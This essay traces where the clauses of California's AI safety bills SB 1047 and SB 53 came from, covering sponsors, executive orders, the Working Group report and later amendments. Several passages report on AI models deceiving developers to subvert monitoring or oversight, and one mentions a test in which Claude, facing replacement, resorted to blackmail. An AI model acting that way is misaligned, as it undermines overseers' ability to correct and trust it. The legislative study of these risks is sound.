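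The Action Fund is clearly a safety advocate. Encode is one too, though it also campaigns on other harms from AI. Economic Security California Action is a progressive economic group whose main concern in this bill was the market power of large technology companies, so it does not count as a safety advocate.

### The safety protocol before it was law

The central clause of SB 1047 required a "safety and security protocol". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the version of 20 March. Before training a very large model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as the ability to help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. If it couldn't, it had to write a protocol that specified its tests and explained how it would prevent critical harms, give the state a copy, and review the protocol every year.

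Wiener was only partly right when he told the committee that the bill's duties followed "responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers", because a non-profit helped to invent the practice. ARC Evals, which renamed itself METR in December 2023, had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities. In September 2023 it proposed that companies adopt "responsible scaling policies". A company would state in advance which capabilities it could handle safely with its existing precautions, test its models for more dangerous ones, and stop deploying or scaling up if it found them before better precautions were ready. METR mostly does research and testing, but it counts as a safety advocate under the definition used here.

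Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its general proposal, and thanked ARC Evals for its help. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter security and deployment rules, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety precautions.

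Wiener's outline, which demanded "responsible scaling", came out several days before either document. Few people outside the field would have used that phrase at the time, so someone who knew the work in progress had probably spoken to his office. The small circle of researchers with that knowledge included both ARC Evals and Anthropic, so it is unclear who passed the phrase on.

Governments then spread the idea. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. OpenAI released its own framework in December. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

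Calvin described SB 1047 to 80,000 Hours as a way of writing the White House and Seoul commitments into law. That may be a fair summary of the bill's purpose, but the protocol clause can't have come from the Seoul commitments, because it was published two months before them. The White House commitments of July 2023 predate the clause, and the Judiciary Committee's staff cited them at length, but they did not include a promise to decide in advance what to do if a test went badly.

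The Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill, knew METR's work. Its letter supporting the bill quoted METR's warning that developers now needed to check whether new models could replicate autonomously or cause catastrophic harm. The quotation is a further clue that the protocol clause came from METR's proposal, but it doesn't show that anyone copied it.

Wiener's office and the sponsors turned voluntary policy into legal duty, and changed the idea considerably in doing so. Under a voluntary policy, a company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them, whereas SB 1047 defined the harms and let the Attorney General act if a company's precautions fell short. The March version went further and required developers to follow all "covered guidance", which included practices generally recognised by experts "in academia or the nonprofit sector". Safety groups could have helped set binding standards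 this way without another vote. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the guidance requirement unworkable. The reference to non-profits was gone by early June, and an Assembly committee then deleted the whole definition.

### What the executive orders supplied

Wiener said the bill drew heavily on Biden's executive order, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. The 10^26 threshold is one example. Calvin also traced the bill's three main categories of danger to the order: weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that cause havoc on their own. SB 1047 added a minimum of $500 million in damage for the last two.

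The bill's clearest borrowing is in its rules for computing clusters. Operators would have had to check the identity of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask what it was for, and keep records for seven years. The definition of a cluster as machines "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second comes from Biden's order. The list of payment details goes back to Executive Order 13984, Trump's order on foreign hackers. Both lists include credit card numbers and a "virtual currency wallet or wallet address identifier".

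Wording this unusual is close to proof that the text came from federal officials, not a safety group. RAND's Jeff Alstott also recommended customer checks, but his recommendation matches the bill only in subject. California's drafters made two substantive changes. They extended the checks from foreign customers to all customers, and they required operators to be able to shut down the machines in an emergency.

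### Clauses that opponents and committees rewrote

The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. In April the Judiciary Committee's staff called this a "kill switch" covering all copies and derivative models. That alarmed open-source developers, who let anyone download their models and can't turn off a copy on a stranger's computer. By June the text covered only machines in the possession of the developer or a cluster operator, but its exceptions were hard to follow. The June amendments, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), expressly limited the duty to copies that the developer controls. The film-maker maintains that claims about kill switches in open models were false from the start. It is unclear who first proposed the clause. It fits safety advocates' fear of losing control of an AI system, but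 that doesn't show that it came from them.

The ban on releasing dangerous models, by contrast, became stricter. Under the March version, developers were to "refrain from" releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The Assembly committee's staff looked up "refrain" in Merriam-Webster, concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to try their best, and rewrote the clause as an outright prohibition. The idea and the standard of unreasonable risk had come from Wiener and the sponsors. By the time of the rewrite, the bill no longer included a separate instruction, similar to the pauses in METR's proposal, not to start training if the risk was unreasonable.

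One of the opponents' complaints made the bill stricter. SB 1047 originally exempted developers from most duties if they could show that a model had no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to determine this before training, when there was no model to test. In April the Senate committee answered that the Chamber had misread the clause, since a developer who couldn't determine this could still train the model with safeguards in place. In June the Assembly committee quoted the same complaint with approval and removed the exemption. Every covered developer then had to write a protocol and assess risks.

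Wiener's 2023 outline included the state agency, and SB 1047 made it a Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology. The Assembly committee moved the division to another agency and placed it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community. The committee had just given the division power to change the compute thresholds and accredit auditors, and it wanted the board overseeing it to represent a range of views. The board therefore originated with the committee, though somebody may have suggested it privately.

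An early version of the bill required the division to run confidential meetings where developers could share safety practices without breaking antitrust law, much like the safe harbor Alstott had proposed. The June version dropped this requirement.

The Future of Life Institute, a safety advocate outside the drafting group, supported the bill without sponsoring it, and one of its four requested changes was reflected in the June text. In its letter to the Senate committee, it asked Wiener to remove the $500 million minimum, count property damage from weapons of mass destruction, limit private donations to CalCompute, and strengthen the auditing of developers. The June text kept the minimum, still counted harm from such weapons only if it involved mass casualties, and still allowed private donations, but it made independent audits compulsory from 2028. The institute's request for stronger auditing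 is on record, but the Senate committee's staff had made the same suggestion in their own words.

### Whistleblowers, CalCompute and penalties

SB 1047 would have barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the Attorney General that the company was breaking the law. The Assembly analysis opens with a June 2024 letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for more freedom to warn the public. That letter may have strengthened support for the clause, but it can't be the source, because the bill's March text already included the protection. It is unclear which of the drafters proposed it.

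The origin of CalCompute is disputed, but it probably didn't come from the safety advocates. The proposal was for a publicly owned computing cluster where academics, start-ups and community groups could develop AI without paying a large technology company for access. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits the idea to Economic Security Project Action, the national organisation behind the California sponsor. But CalCompute was already in SB 294, which Calvin says came before Wiener looked for sponsors, so either the group had talked to Wiener earlier or the idea came from someone else. GovTech described CalCompute as a state version of a national research cloud, a project that Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy of Stanford had promoted since 2020. Li later became one of SB 1047's best-known opponents.

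Economic Security California Action has a better claim to the rule that cloud companies and model developers must publish their prices and not discriminate between customers. In its letter, the group complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that smaller firms need. The rule had little to do with catastrophe, and it was in the bill when it was introduced, with the group already a sponsor. This still doesn't document that the group drafted the rule, since Calvin credited the sponsors only collectively.

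The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of developing a model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. If there was harm or an imminent threat, a court could also order the developer to shut down or delete the model. None of the letters in the two committee analyses asks for those percentages.

### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

In July 2024 Anthropic sent Wiener a letter offering to support the bill if he changed it. Anthropic wanted the state to intervene mainly after a catastrophe, with courts considering the quality of a company's protocol when judging whether it had taken enough care. It also asked Wiener to drop the Frontier Model Division, the customer checks and the pricing rule. Calvin says Anthropic was neutral at the time, although many people read the letter as opposition.

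The bill's last major amendments came in August, in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. Fortune (2024) reported that they addressed many of the industry's concerns. Several correspond to Anthropic's requests:

| Anthropic's request | The August text |
|---|---|
| Little or no enforcement before harm occurs | Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Judge a developer's care partly by its protocol | Developers must take "reasonable care", and the quality of the protocol counts |
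| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division abolished, but the board stays and grows from five members to nine |
| Drop customer checks | Checks stay |

Other changes addressed objections from start-ups and open-source developers. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state, after opponents had warned that founders might go to prison. Someone who modified an existing large model would have a developer's duties only if they spent at least $10 million on the additional training. A June amendment had already limited the bill to models that cost at least $100 million to train, because falling computing costs would otherwise have brought more and more models under it. Encode had cited the same figure in its letter to reassure senators that the bill would affect only giant projects.

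Anthropic's letter documents its requests, and Calvin confirmed that the drafters accepted "a good fraction" of them, though sometimes in other forms. But he said the division was also abolished because California had a severe budget deficit and the Appropriations Committee wanted to save money. Both reasons can be true. The film-maker offers a possible explanation for the demand that failed: Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and the owner of the largest cloud business, disliked the customer checks, while safety-minded employees at Anthropic wanted the company to back the bill.

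On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company wasn't certain. Astral Codex Ten slightly overstates this by counting it as support. Because of its letters, Anthropic has a clearer link to specific changes in SB 1047 than any single safety group, including the sponsors, whose individual drafts are not public.

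### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill, but his veto message said that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted the passage on safety protocols in its analysis of SB 53.

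Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He thought any framework had to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading and keep pace with the technology.

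The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had already made Newsom's main argument for the veto in April, when it told the Senate committee that smaller models could present much greater risks than large ones. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone sincerely believed this argument, because the bill's opponents had wanted fewer rules for small models. If a safety group had made an argument in a letter and it later appeared in a law, critics would call that influence. By the same standard, the coalition influenced the veto, although the objection is obvious enough that Newsom could have reached it without the coalition.

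The film-maker makes a similar case about the opposition as a whole, claiming that talking points from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz appeared first in Fei-Fei Li's criticism of the bill, then in letters from members of Congress, and finally in a statement by Nancy Pelosi. According to Calvin, Pelosi cited Li, so the link between them is well supported. The evidence for the earlier links is that similar arguments appeared in sequence, but many people in the industry shared those arguments.

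### Which clauses survived

Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and added safety duties later. In March, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act, which MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) describes as inspired by SB 1047. The wording the two bills share on reportable incidents strongly supports this. Both list a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", followed by the same six ways a developer might lose control of a model's weights.

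The table compares SB 1047's clauses with SB 53 in its final form and with the RAISE Act as Bores first introduced it.

| Clause in SB 1047 | SB 53 | First RAISE bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | No; a July 2025 draft asked only for disclosure | No | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | No | No | Dropped |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | No | No | Dropped |
| Published, uniform prices | No | No | Dropped |
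| CalCompute | Yes, if the state funds it | No | SB 53 only |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | No | Yes | RAISE only |
| Independent audit | No; removed before passage | Yes | RAISE only |
| Penalties as a share of a model's cost | No; up to $1 million | Yes; 5%, then 15%, of computing costs | RAISE only |
| Safety and security protocol | Yes, as a "frontier AI framework" | Yes | Both |
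| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for employees who work on safety risks | Yes, including contractors | Both |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, usually within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours | Both |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 only, with a revenue test for the main duties | Yes, both figures | Both, in part |

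## California SB 53: where its main clauses came from

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, about three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It began as a placeholder, and its safety duties for AI companies did not appear until 8 July. Wiener and the bill's supporters attributed those duties to a report by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the experts Newsom had turned to after his veto. SB 1047 and SB 53's sponsors are the other plausible sources of the duties. The three sources are hard to separate because two of the sponsors had also sponsored SB 1047, and the Working Group existed only because of the dispute over that bill.

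### The bill before July

Wiener first replaced the bill's placeholder text on 27 February, according to LegiScan's dated history, *CA SB53* (2025). The new text protected employees of AI companies who warned of a "critical risk" and created a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 1047. It had no rules on testing models or publishing safety plans. About a week later, MultiState reported that people following the bill largely expected Wiener to add safety rules once Newsom's experts had made their recommendations. If they were right, he had already decided to add them before he knew what the experts would recommend.

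The drafters of SB 53 almost certainly copied its whistleblower clause from SB 1047 and missed a line when they updated it. In the February text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), the protection extends to contractors and unpaid advisers who deal with "the risk of critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives". SB 53 doesn't define a covered model or a critical harm. Both terms come from SB 1047, and drafters starting from scratch would have had no reason to use them.

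The date also rules out the Working Group's report as the clause's origin, because the group published its first draft on 18 March, 19 days after Wiener put the clause into the bill. The sponsors later told legislators that SB 53 "mirrored" the group's recommendation on whistleblowers, and the two do match.

The February text took its definition of a foundation model almost word for word from Biden's executive order. Such a model had to be trained on broad data, use self-supervision and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. The text defined a critical risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, up from $500 million in SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Bores introduced about a week later, had the same two figures. The two offices could have chosen both independently, but it is more likely that they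 or their advisers had discussed them. It is unclear who chose the figures.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) had received no timely opposition to this version when it heard the bill on 8 April, and the Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May. An Assembly committee approved it on 1 July. A week later Wiener replaced it with a much larger bill. The version the Senate passed in May therefore contained none of the safety duties. LegiScan records both the February and the July changes as "author's amendments", so Wiener submitted them himself and no committee imposed them.

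### The text of 8 July

The July text applied to "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It required them to tell the public how they managed "catastrophic risk", the new name for critical risk. The Attorney General could sue those who didn't, though the text left the size of the fines blank. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that on social media Wiener summed up the difference from SB 1047 as "No liability", because a developer would not have to pay for harm its model caused.

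| Clause | July wording in brief | Earliest known source | Outside group with the best claim, and grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write, follow and publish a "safety and security protocol" for catastrophic risks | SB 1047 | SB 1047's sponsors: documented drafting |
| Transparency report | With each new model, publish risk assessments, the access given to outside testers and the reasons for any risky release | Working Group report | Working Group: documented request |
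| Internal use | Assess catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, and publish the results | Working Group report | Working Group: documented request |
| Incident reporting | Report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days; the public may report too | SB 1047; Working Group report for public reports | SB 1047's sponsors: documented drafting |
| Deceptive models | Count it as an incident if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke this | The July text itself | Safety advocates: match only |
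| False statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | SB 53's February text | SB 53's sponsors: match only |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish staff who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act | SB 1047 | SB 1047's sponsors: documented drafting |
| CalCompute | Plan a public computing cluster, if the state funds it | Wiener's 2023 outline, SB 294 | Economic Security California Action: match only |

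The "documented drafting" label in the table is based on Nathan Calvin's account, which credited SB 1047's sponsors as a group. The label applies only to the SB 1047 versions of the clauses, since nobody has given a comparable public account of who rewrote them for SB 53.

### What the drafters kept from SB 1047

The July text of SB 53 still called the safety framework a "safety and security protocol", its name in SB 1047. The framework therefore descends, through SB 1047, from the voluntary policies that METR proposed in 2023. But the July text required much less than SB 1047, which required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Under the July text, developers had to describe what they do, including "how, if at all" they exclude some models from the protocol, and then follow that description.

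By 2025 most of the companies concerned had published such policies, and the sponsors cited this in arguing for the bill. In a press release of 9 July, Encode AI (2025) said that SB 53 "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a fair description of the framework clause. The clause's history is also rather circular, because METR helped start the commitments that the sponsors later cited.

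Incident reporting changed more. The July text gave developers 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours in SB 1047. Nobody involved has publicly explained the new deadline, but American drug makers also have 15 days to report serious, unexpected side effects, and the EU's AI Act normally gives providers of high-risk systems the same time to report serious incidents. The drafters also replaced most of the old list of incidents. Under SB 1047, a model that acted without a user's request could trigger a report, while in the July text a loss of control counted only if it caused death, injury or damage.

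The ban on false statements grew out of the whistleblower clause. In February SB 53 protected employees who reported that a developer had made "false or misleading statements about its management of critical risk", although nothing in the bill prohibited such statements. In July the drafters turned nearly the same words into a prohibition, adding "materially" and covering statements about the risk itself. The ban fits the Working Group's emphasis on transparency, but its wording is older than the group's first draft. It is unclear who wrote the February phrase. The sponsors defended it in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, but it was already in the bill by then, so the letter is not evidence that they requested it.

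### What the drafters took from the Working Group

Three academics led the Working Group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had campaigned against SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which contains the group's final recommendations, came out on 17 June, three weeks before the bill's July text. For the hearing on 16 July, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote an analysis that sets passages from the report beside the bill's clauses.

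Some matches are too close to be accidental. The best example is a minor clause that let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" as the technology changed. The Working Group had written that thresholds differ in "determination time, measurability, and external verifiability". The bill required the Attorney General to consider whether a company can know before training that the rules will apply to it, how complicated this is to determine, and the "external verifiability" of the answer. These are the same three properties in the same order, so whoever drafted the clause had the report or an early version of it.

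The evidence is nearly as good for the clause on internal use, which covers models that a company uses itself, perhaps to write code or do research, before customers see them. The Working Group warned that capable systems might deceive people to reach their goals, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms", and said that internal testing needed oversight too. The July text required developers to assess the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. Safety researchers use similar language, so the shared phrase alone wouldn't do much to prove that the clause came from the report. But the sponsors, who were in a position to know, also wrote that this requirement directly mirrored the report.

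The transparency report has a similar history. The Working Group asked for more openness about risk assessments made before a model's release, by developers and by outsiders, and the July text required developers to publish both. The sponsors wrote that the duty to explain a decision to release a dangerous model has its "basis" in a single sentence about how openness about "safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) shows how developers justify their decisions. They also traced some elements of the safety framework to Stanford's transparency index. These probably include the duty to say how far outsiders could reproduce a company's risk assessments, since the index scores companies on that. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the Working Group's report, also led the work on the index. The sponsors' word is the only direct evidence that the drafters drew on either the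 sentence or the index.

The Working Group recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. The July text followed this recommendation by letting members of the public send reports, which the Attorney General could choose to review. The drafters took mandatory reporting by developers from SB 1047 and probably took voluntary reporting from the Working Group's report.

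The committee's analysis isn't entirely independent of the sponsors. Staff and sponsors quoted some of the same passages about transparency, incidents and whistleblowers from the report. The staff may have worked from the sponsors' letter, or both may have used material from Wiener's office. The staff also found differences, pointing out that the Working Group had called for independent assessment of developers, which Wiener's July text left out.

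Opponents of the bill also quoted the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that SB 53 "diverges from the final findings". They noted that the Working Group wanted policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technology such as search engines already poses. They also noted its advice to use computing power as an "initial filter" at most, whereas the July text used it as the only test of who was covered. Both objections had some merit. Since both sides were quoting the report by July, a quotation from it is weak evidence that a clause came from it. Shared wording is better evidence, but it links only some of the clauses to the report.

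### Whether safety advocates shaped the report

A safety group could have influenced SB 53 by persuading the Working Group, without speaking to Wiener. The Working Group published a draft of its report on 18 March, took comments until April and published the final version in June.

The draft report already contained the main recommendations. On the day it came out, Encode (2025) welcomed its advice on independent audits and whistleblower protection, and claimed that both included "key provisions of SB 1047". MultiState also found that the draft's principles closely resembled the vetoed bill. Wiener said that the report built on conversations "we began in the legislature last year". Encode and Wiener had an interest in saying so, but MultiState tracks state legislation professionally and had less reason to favor either bill. If they are right, some of SB 1047's ideas reached SB 53 through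 the report, with the endorsement of the governor's own experts, one of whom had opposed SB 1047.

People on all sides commented on the draft report. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, praised the inclusion of a section on whistleblowers and suggested changes to it. They wrote in their own names but work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group that is at most a borderline safety advocate. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), also of the institute and writing under the same title, praised the draft for recognising that different policies need different rules about which models they cover. According to Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, the institute's staff also sent comments on liability and insurance, which Wiener kept out of the July text.

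CDT (2025), a civil-liberties group, also commented on the draft, as did small technology firms through ACT | The App Association's *Comments of ACT* (2025). The sections on whistleblowers and on which models to cover were already in the draft, so none of these comments can be their source, though the comments could have changed the details.

The final report did differ from the draft in at least one way that mattered for the bill. It quoted a warning OpenAI published in April, after the draft, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The Assembly committee's staff later used this quotation, and a similar one from Google, to justify an amendment. The Working Group probably wrote the passage on thresholds, which the July drafters followed closely, for the draft, because it describes the EU's rules "as of March 2025".

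At least one safety advocate also had a chance to influence the text as a reviewer. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) thanks Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is a safety advocate by the definition used here. Anderljung was the lead author of the Centre's 2023 proposal for registering and reporting on frontier models. The acknowledgments also name Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research who now campaigns on its dangers, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Law professors reviewed the draft too. But the acknowledgments don't record what any reviewer asked for or whether the Working Group agreed.

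### What the sponsors contributed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April hearing already listed all three sponsors: Encode, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. Secure AI Project, a safety group co-founded by Thomas Woodside, took the place of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, who had described the drafting of SB 1047, had moved from the Action Fund to Encode, where he was now general counsel and worked on SB 53.

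This makes it likely that the sponsors helped write SB 53. They knew the old text well, and California sponsors often supply wording. But their public statements don't say so. In Encode AI's July release, Calvin said the bill "builds off the Working Group's insights", and Woodside said it gave the public "visibility" into how companies keep AI secure. Their silence about who wrote the bill may reflect modesty or their need for Newsom's signature.

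The April letter is the earliest detailed argument from all three. They wrote that AI companies bind employees with broad non-disclosure agreements, and that dangerous behaviour in a nearly unregulated industry might be legal, so ordinary whistleblower law wouldn't protect someone who reported it. The Working Group made a similar argument in its final report. Before either, AI company employees had complained in a public letter in June 2024 that whistleblower protections cover only illegal conduct.

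#### The clause on deceptive models

The clause that looks most like the work of safety advocates required a developer to report a model that used "deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody came to harm. Safety advocates in particular fear this kind of deception. SB 1047's list of incidents did not mention it. The Working Group cited deceptive behaviour as a reason for internal oversight, but in the passages that the committee's staff and the sponsors quoted, it did not ask developers to report it.

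The wording is a clue to who wrote the clause. It excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Safety researchers, inside companies and out, often set up artificial situations to see whether a model will lie or cheat. In one that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it resorted to blackmail. Without the exception, companies could have had to send the Attorney General a report each time such a test elicited deception. The drafter clearly knew how this research works. That is consistent with Encode and Secure AI Project, but also with the AI companies, which had the most reason to want the exception.

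Bengio mentioned the same blackmail experiments in his statement for Encode's release, a day after Wiener added the clause. No safety group is on record asking for the clause earlier, so the evidence that these groups wrote it is still only a close match.

#### CalCompute and Economic Security California Action

Economic Security California Action cared more about CalCompute than the other sponsors did, which fits the group's economic aims. Its director, Teri Olle, devoted most of her July statement to the cluster, which she called "a public option for cloud computing". She argued it would open up a resource that "a tiny handful of wealthy tech companies" now enjoy.

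She did not say that the idea was hers, and that is still doubtful because Wiener included it in his 2023 outline, before he had sponsors. The sponsors said that the cluster "mirrors" one in New York, but that can't have been the model, because New York's governor announced it in January 2024, after Wiener's outline. The Working Group wasn't the source either, since CalCompute was already in the February text before the group's first draft. When the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff explained why California needed the cluster, they quoted an article in which Fei-Fei Li complained that universities lacked computing power. Li's campaign for a national research cloud remains the most plausible inspiration, although nothing links her to the text.

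Organised labour may also have influenced the clause. Under the spring text, state officials would choose the consortium's 14 members from a list of backgrounds that included labour organisations. The July text guaranteed labour three seats. Two union bodies, SEIU California and a council of iron workers, joined the list of supporters between April and July. They may have asked for the seats, or they may have supported the bill because it included them.

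### The committee's amendments of 16 July

Wiener called his July text a "working draft" and invited comments. Eight days later the Assembly privacy committee approved it with a long list of changes. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) described them as additional requirements for developers. One of the changes required an annual independent audit from 2030. The committee's analysis says only that Wiener "agreed" to the amendments, but it gives reasons for most of them.

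Apart from the audits, the most important change concerned capability thresholds. A developer would have to publish the level of dangerous ability at which it would take extra precautions, explain how it tested for that level, and say what it would do if a model reached it. The first time a model crossed such a threshold, the developer would also have to tell the Attorney General. The staff argued that Google and OpenAI already described their models in these terms, as quotations in the final Working Group report showed. METR had built its 2023 proposal around such thresholds, so safety advocates have a claim to the idea. But the staff credited the companies' practice and the report, both of which they could have found without a safety group.

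The revenue threshold came from Anthropic. Wiener's text of 8 July had no revenue test, so a start-up with very little income could count as a large developer if it had used enough computing power. The amendment exempted developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less. In a footnote, the staff connected this change to a documented request, a proposal that Anthropic had published on 7 July. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had also objected to relying on computing power alone, but it wanted a test based on a model's abilities and disliked measuring developers by their size.

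Another opponent, Chamber of Progress, attacked the bill's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold". That test was in the February text and Wiener had removed it by 8 July, although the rest of the letter refers to the July version. The committee's amendments used the same figure in a different test, based on how much a company earns rather than how much a model costs.

SB 1047's shutdown clause returned in a milder form. Developers would have to say whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they own and control, but the staff stressed that, unlike under SB 1047, they would not need to have this ability. The duty also excluded copies downloaded by others, an issue that had caused a lot of trouble with open-source developers in 2024.

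The RAISE Act prompted the rule on urgent incidents. New York's legislature had just passed a 72-hour deadline, and the staff asked whether California's 15 days were too slow and whether the Attorney General was the right person to respond to an emergency. Their solution was to require developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury, while still allowing 15 days to report to the Attorney General. The staff's example was a developer discovering that its model had helped someone make a biological weapon.

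The staff also relied on the Working Group for the annual public summaries. Wiener's text would have given incident reports only to the Attorney General. The Working Group had argued that reporting systems help regulators and industry learn from each other's experience, so the amendment required an anonymized annual summary of incidents and whistleblower reports.

The committee also lowered the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50, without explaining why, and filled in the missing fines, which ran from $10,000 for a minor, unknowing violation to $10 million for repeatedly and knowingly endangering lives. The Chamber's coalition, which opposed the bill, had asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The amendment gave developers 30 days, but only for a first violation in the least serious category.

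Most of these changes more likely came from the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, or her staff than from the sponsors. The staff presented them as the committee's amendments and argued for them in their own words. In their letter in the same analysis, the sponsors defended the bill as it stood and asked for none of these changes. They even praised it for demanding little more than companies were already doing, which they would be unlikely to do while campaigning for stricter duties. If they had wanted capability thresholds, they would probably have added them in Wiener's own rewrite a week earlier.

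None of this rules out a private conversation. Sponsors routinely talk to committee staff, and a senator who expects a fight with industry may be glad to have a committee insist on something he already wants. The messages between Wiener's office, the sponsors and the committee in the week before the hearing would probably settle the question, but none are public.

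## California SB 53: what was cut or added before passage

When SB 53 left the Assembly's privacy committee on 16 July 2025, it required more of AI companies than Wiener's draft had. Over the next seven weeks, amendments removed several of the additions and parts of his draft. New versions came out on 2 September, after a vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and on 5 September. The legislature passed the 5 September version, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

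The changes were so substantial that the bill had to go back to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a second hearing on 11 September. Committee staff listed thirteen ways in which Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including the removal of the independent audit, but they did not say which opponent had asked for each change. The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1. The final votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan.

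The table compares the bill after the July hearing with the signed law. The last column gives the strongest earlier request on record for each change. "General" means somebody asked for that kind of change, but not this particular one.

| Subject | After 16 July | As signed | Who had asked, and grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | OpenAI: documented request (general) |
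| Developers below that revenue | No duties | A short public report, and incident reports | Newsom's veto message: documented request (general) |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Chamber of Commerce coalition: match only |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Chamber of Commerce coalition: match only |
| Stolen model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if someone dies or is hurt | Chamber of Progress: documented request (general) |
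| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Summaries go confidentially to the state's emergency office | Chamber of Progress: documented request (general) |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature | Nobody known |
| Local rules on frontier models | Allowed | Pre-empted | Nobody known |
| Equivalent federal rules | No effect | The state may accept them | OpenAI: documented request (general) |

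The 2 September version already had the $500 million threshold, according to an Assembly floor analysis. The analysis is good evidence for that figure, which was new, but its writer reused a lot of older text. The opening summary even says computing clusters must identify their customers, a duty that was in SB 1047 and not in SB 53. The analysis also describes the Attorney General's power to update definitions and the protection of contractors, but this is poor evidence that those provisions were still in the bill and that Wiener gave them up only in the last three days.

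### A threshold the registered opponents did not want

The higher revenue threshold of $500 million is hard to attribute to the bill's registered opponents. The main opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote jointly that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They quoted the governor's expert Working Group, which had advised against "customary developer-level metrics" and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build risky models.

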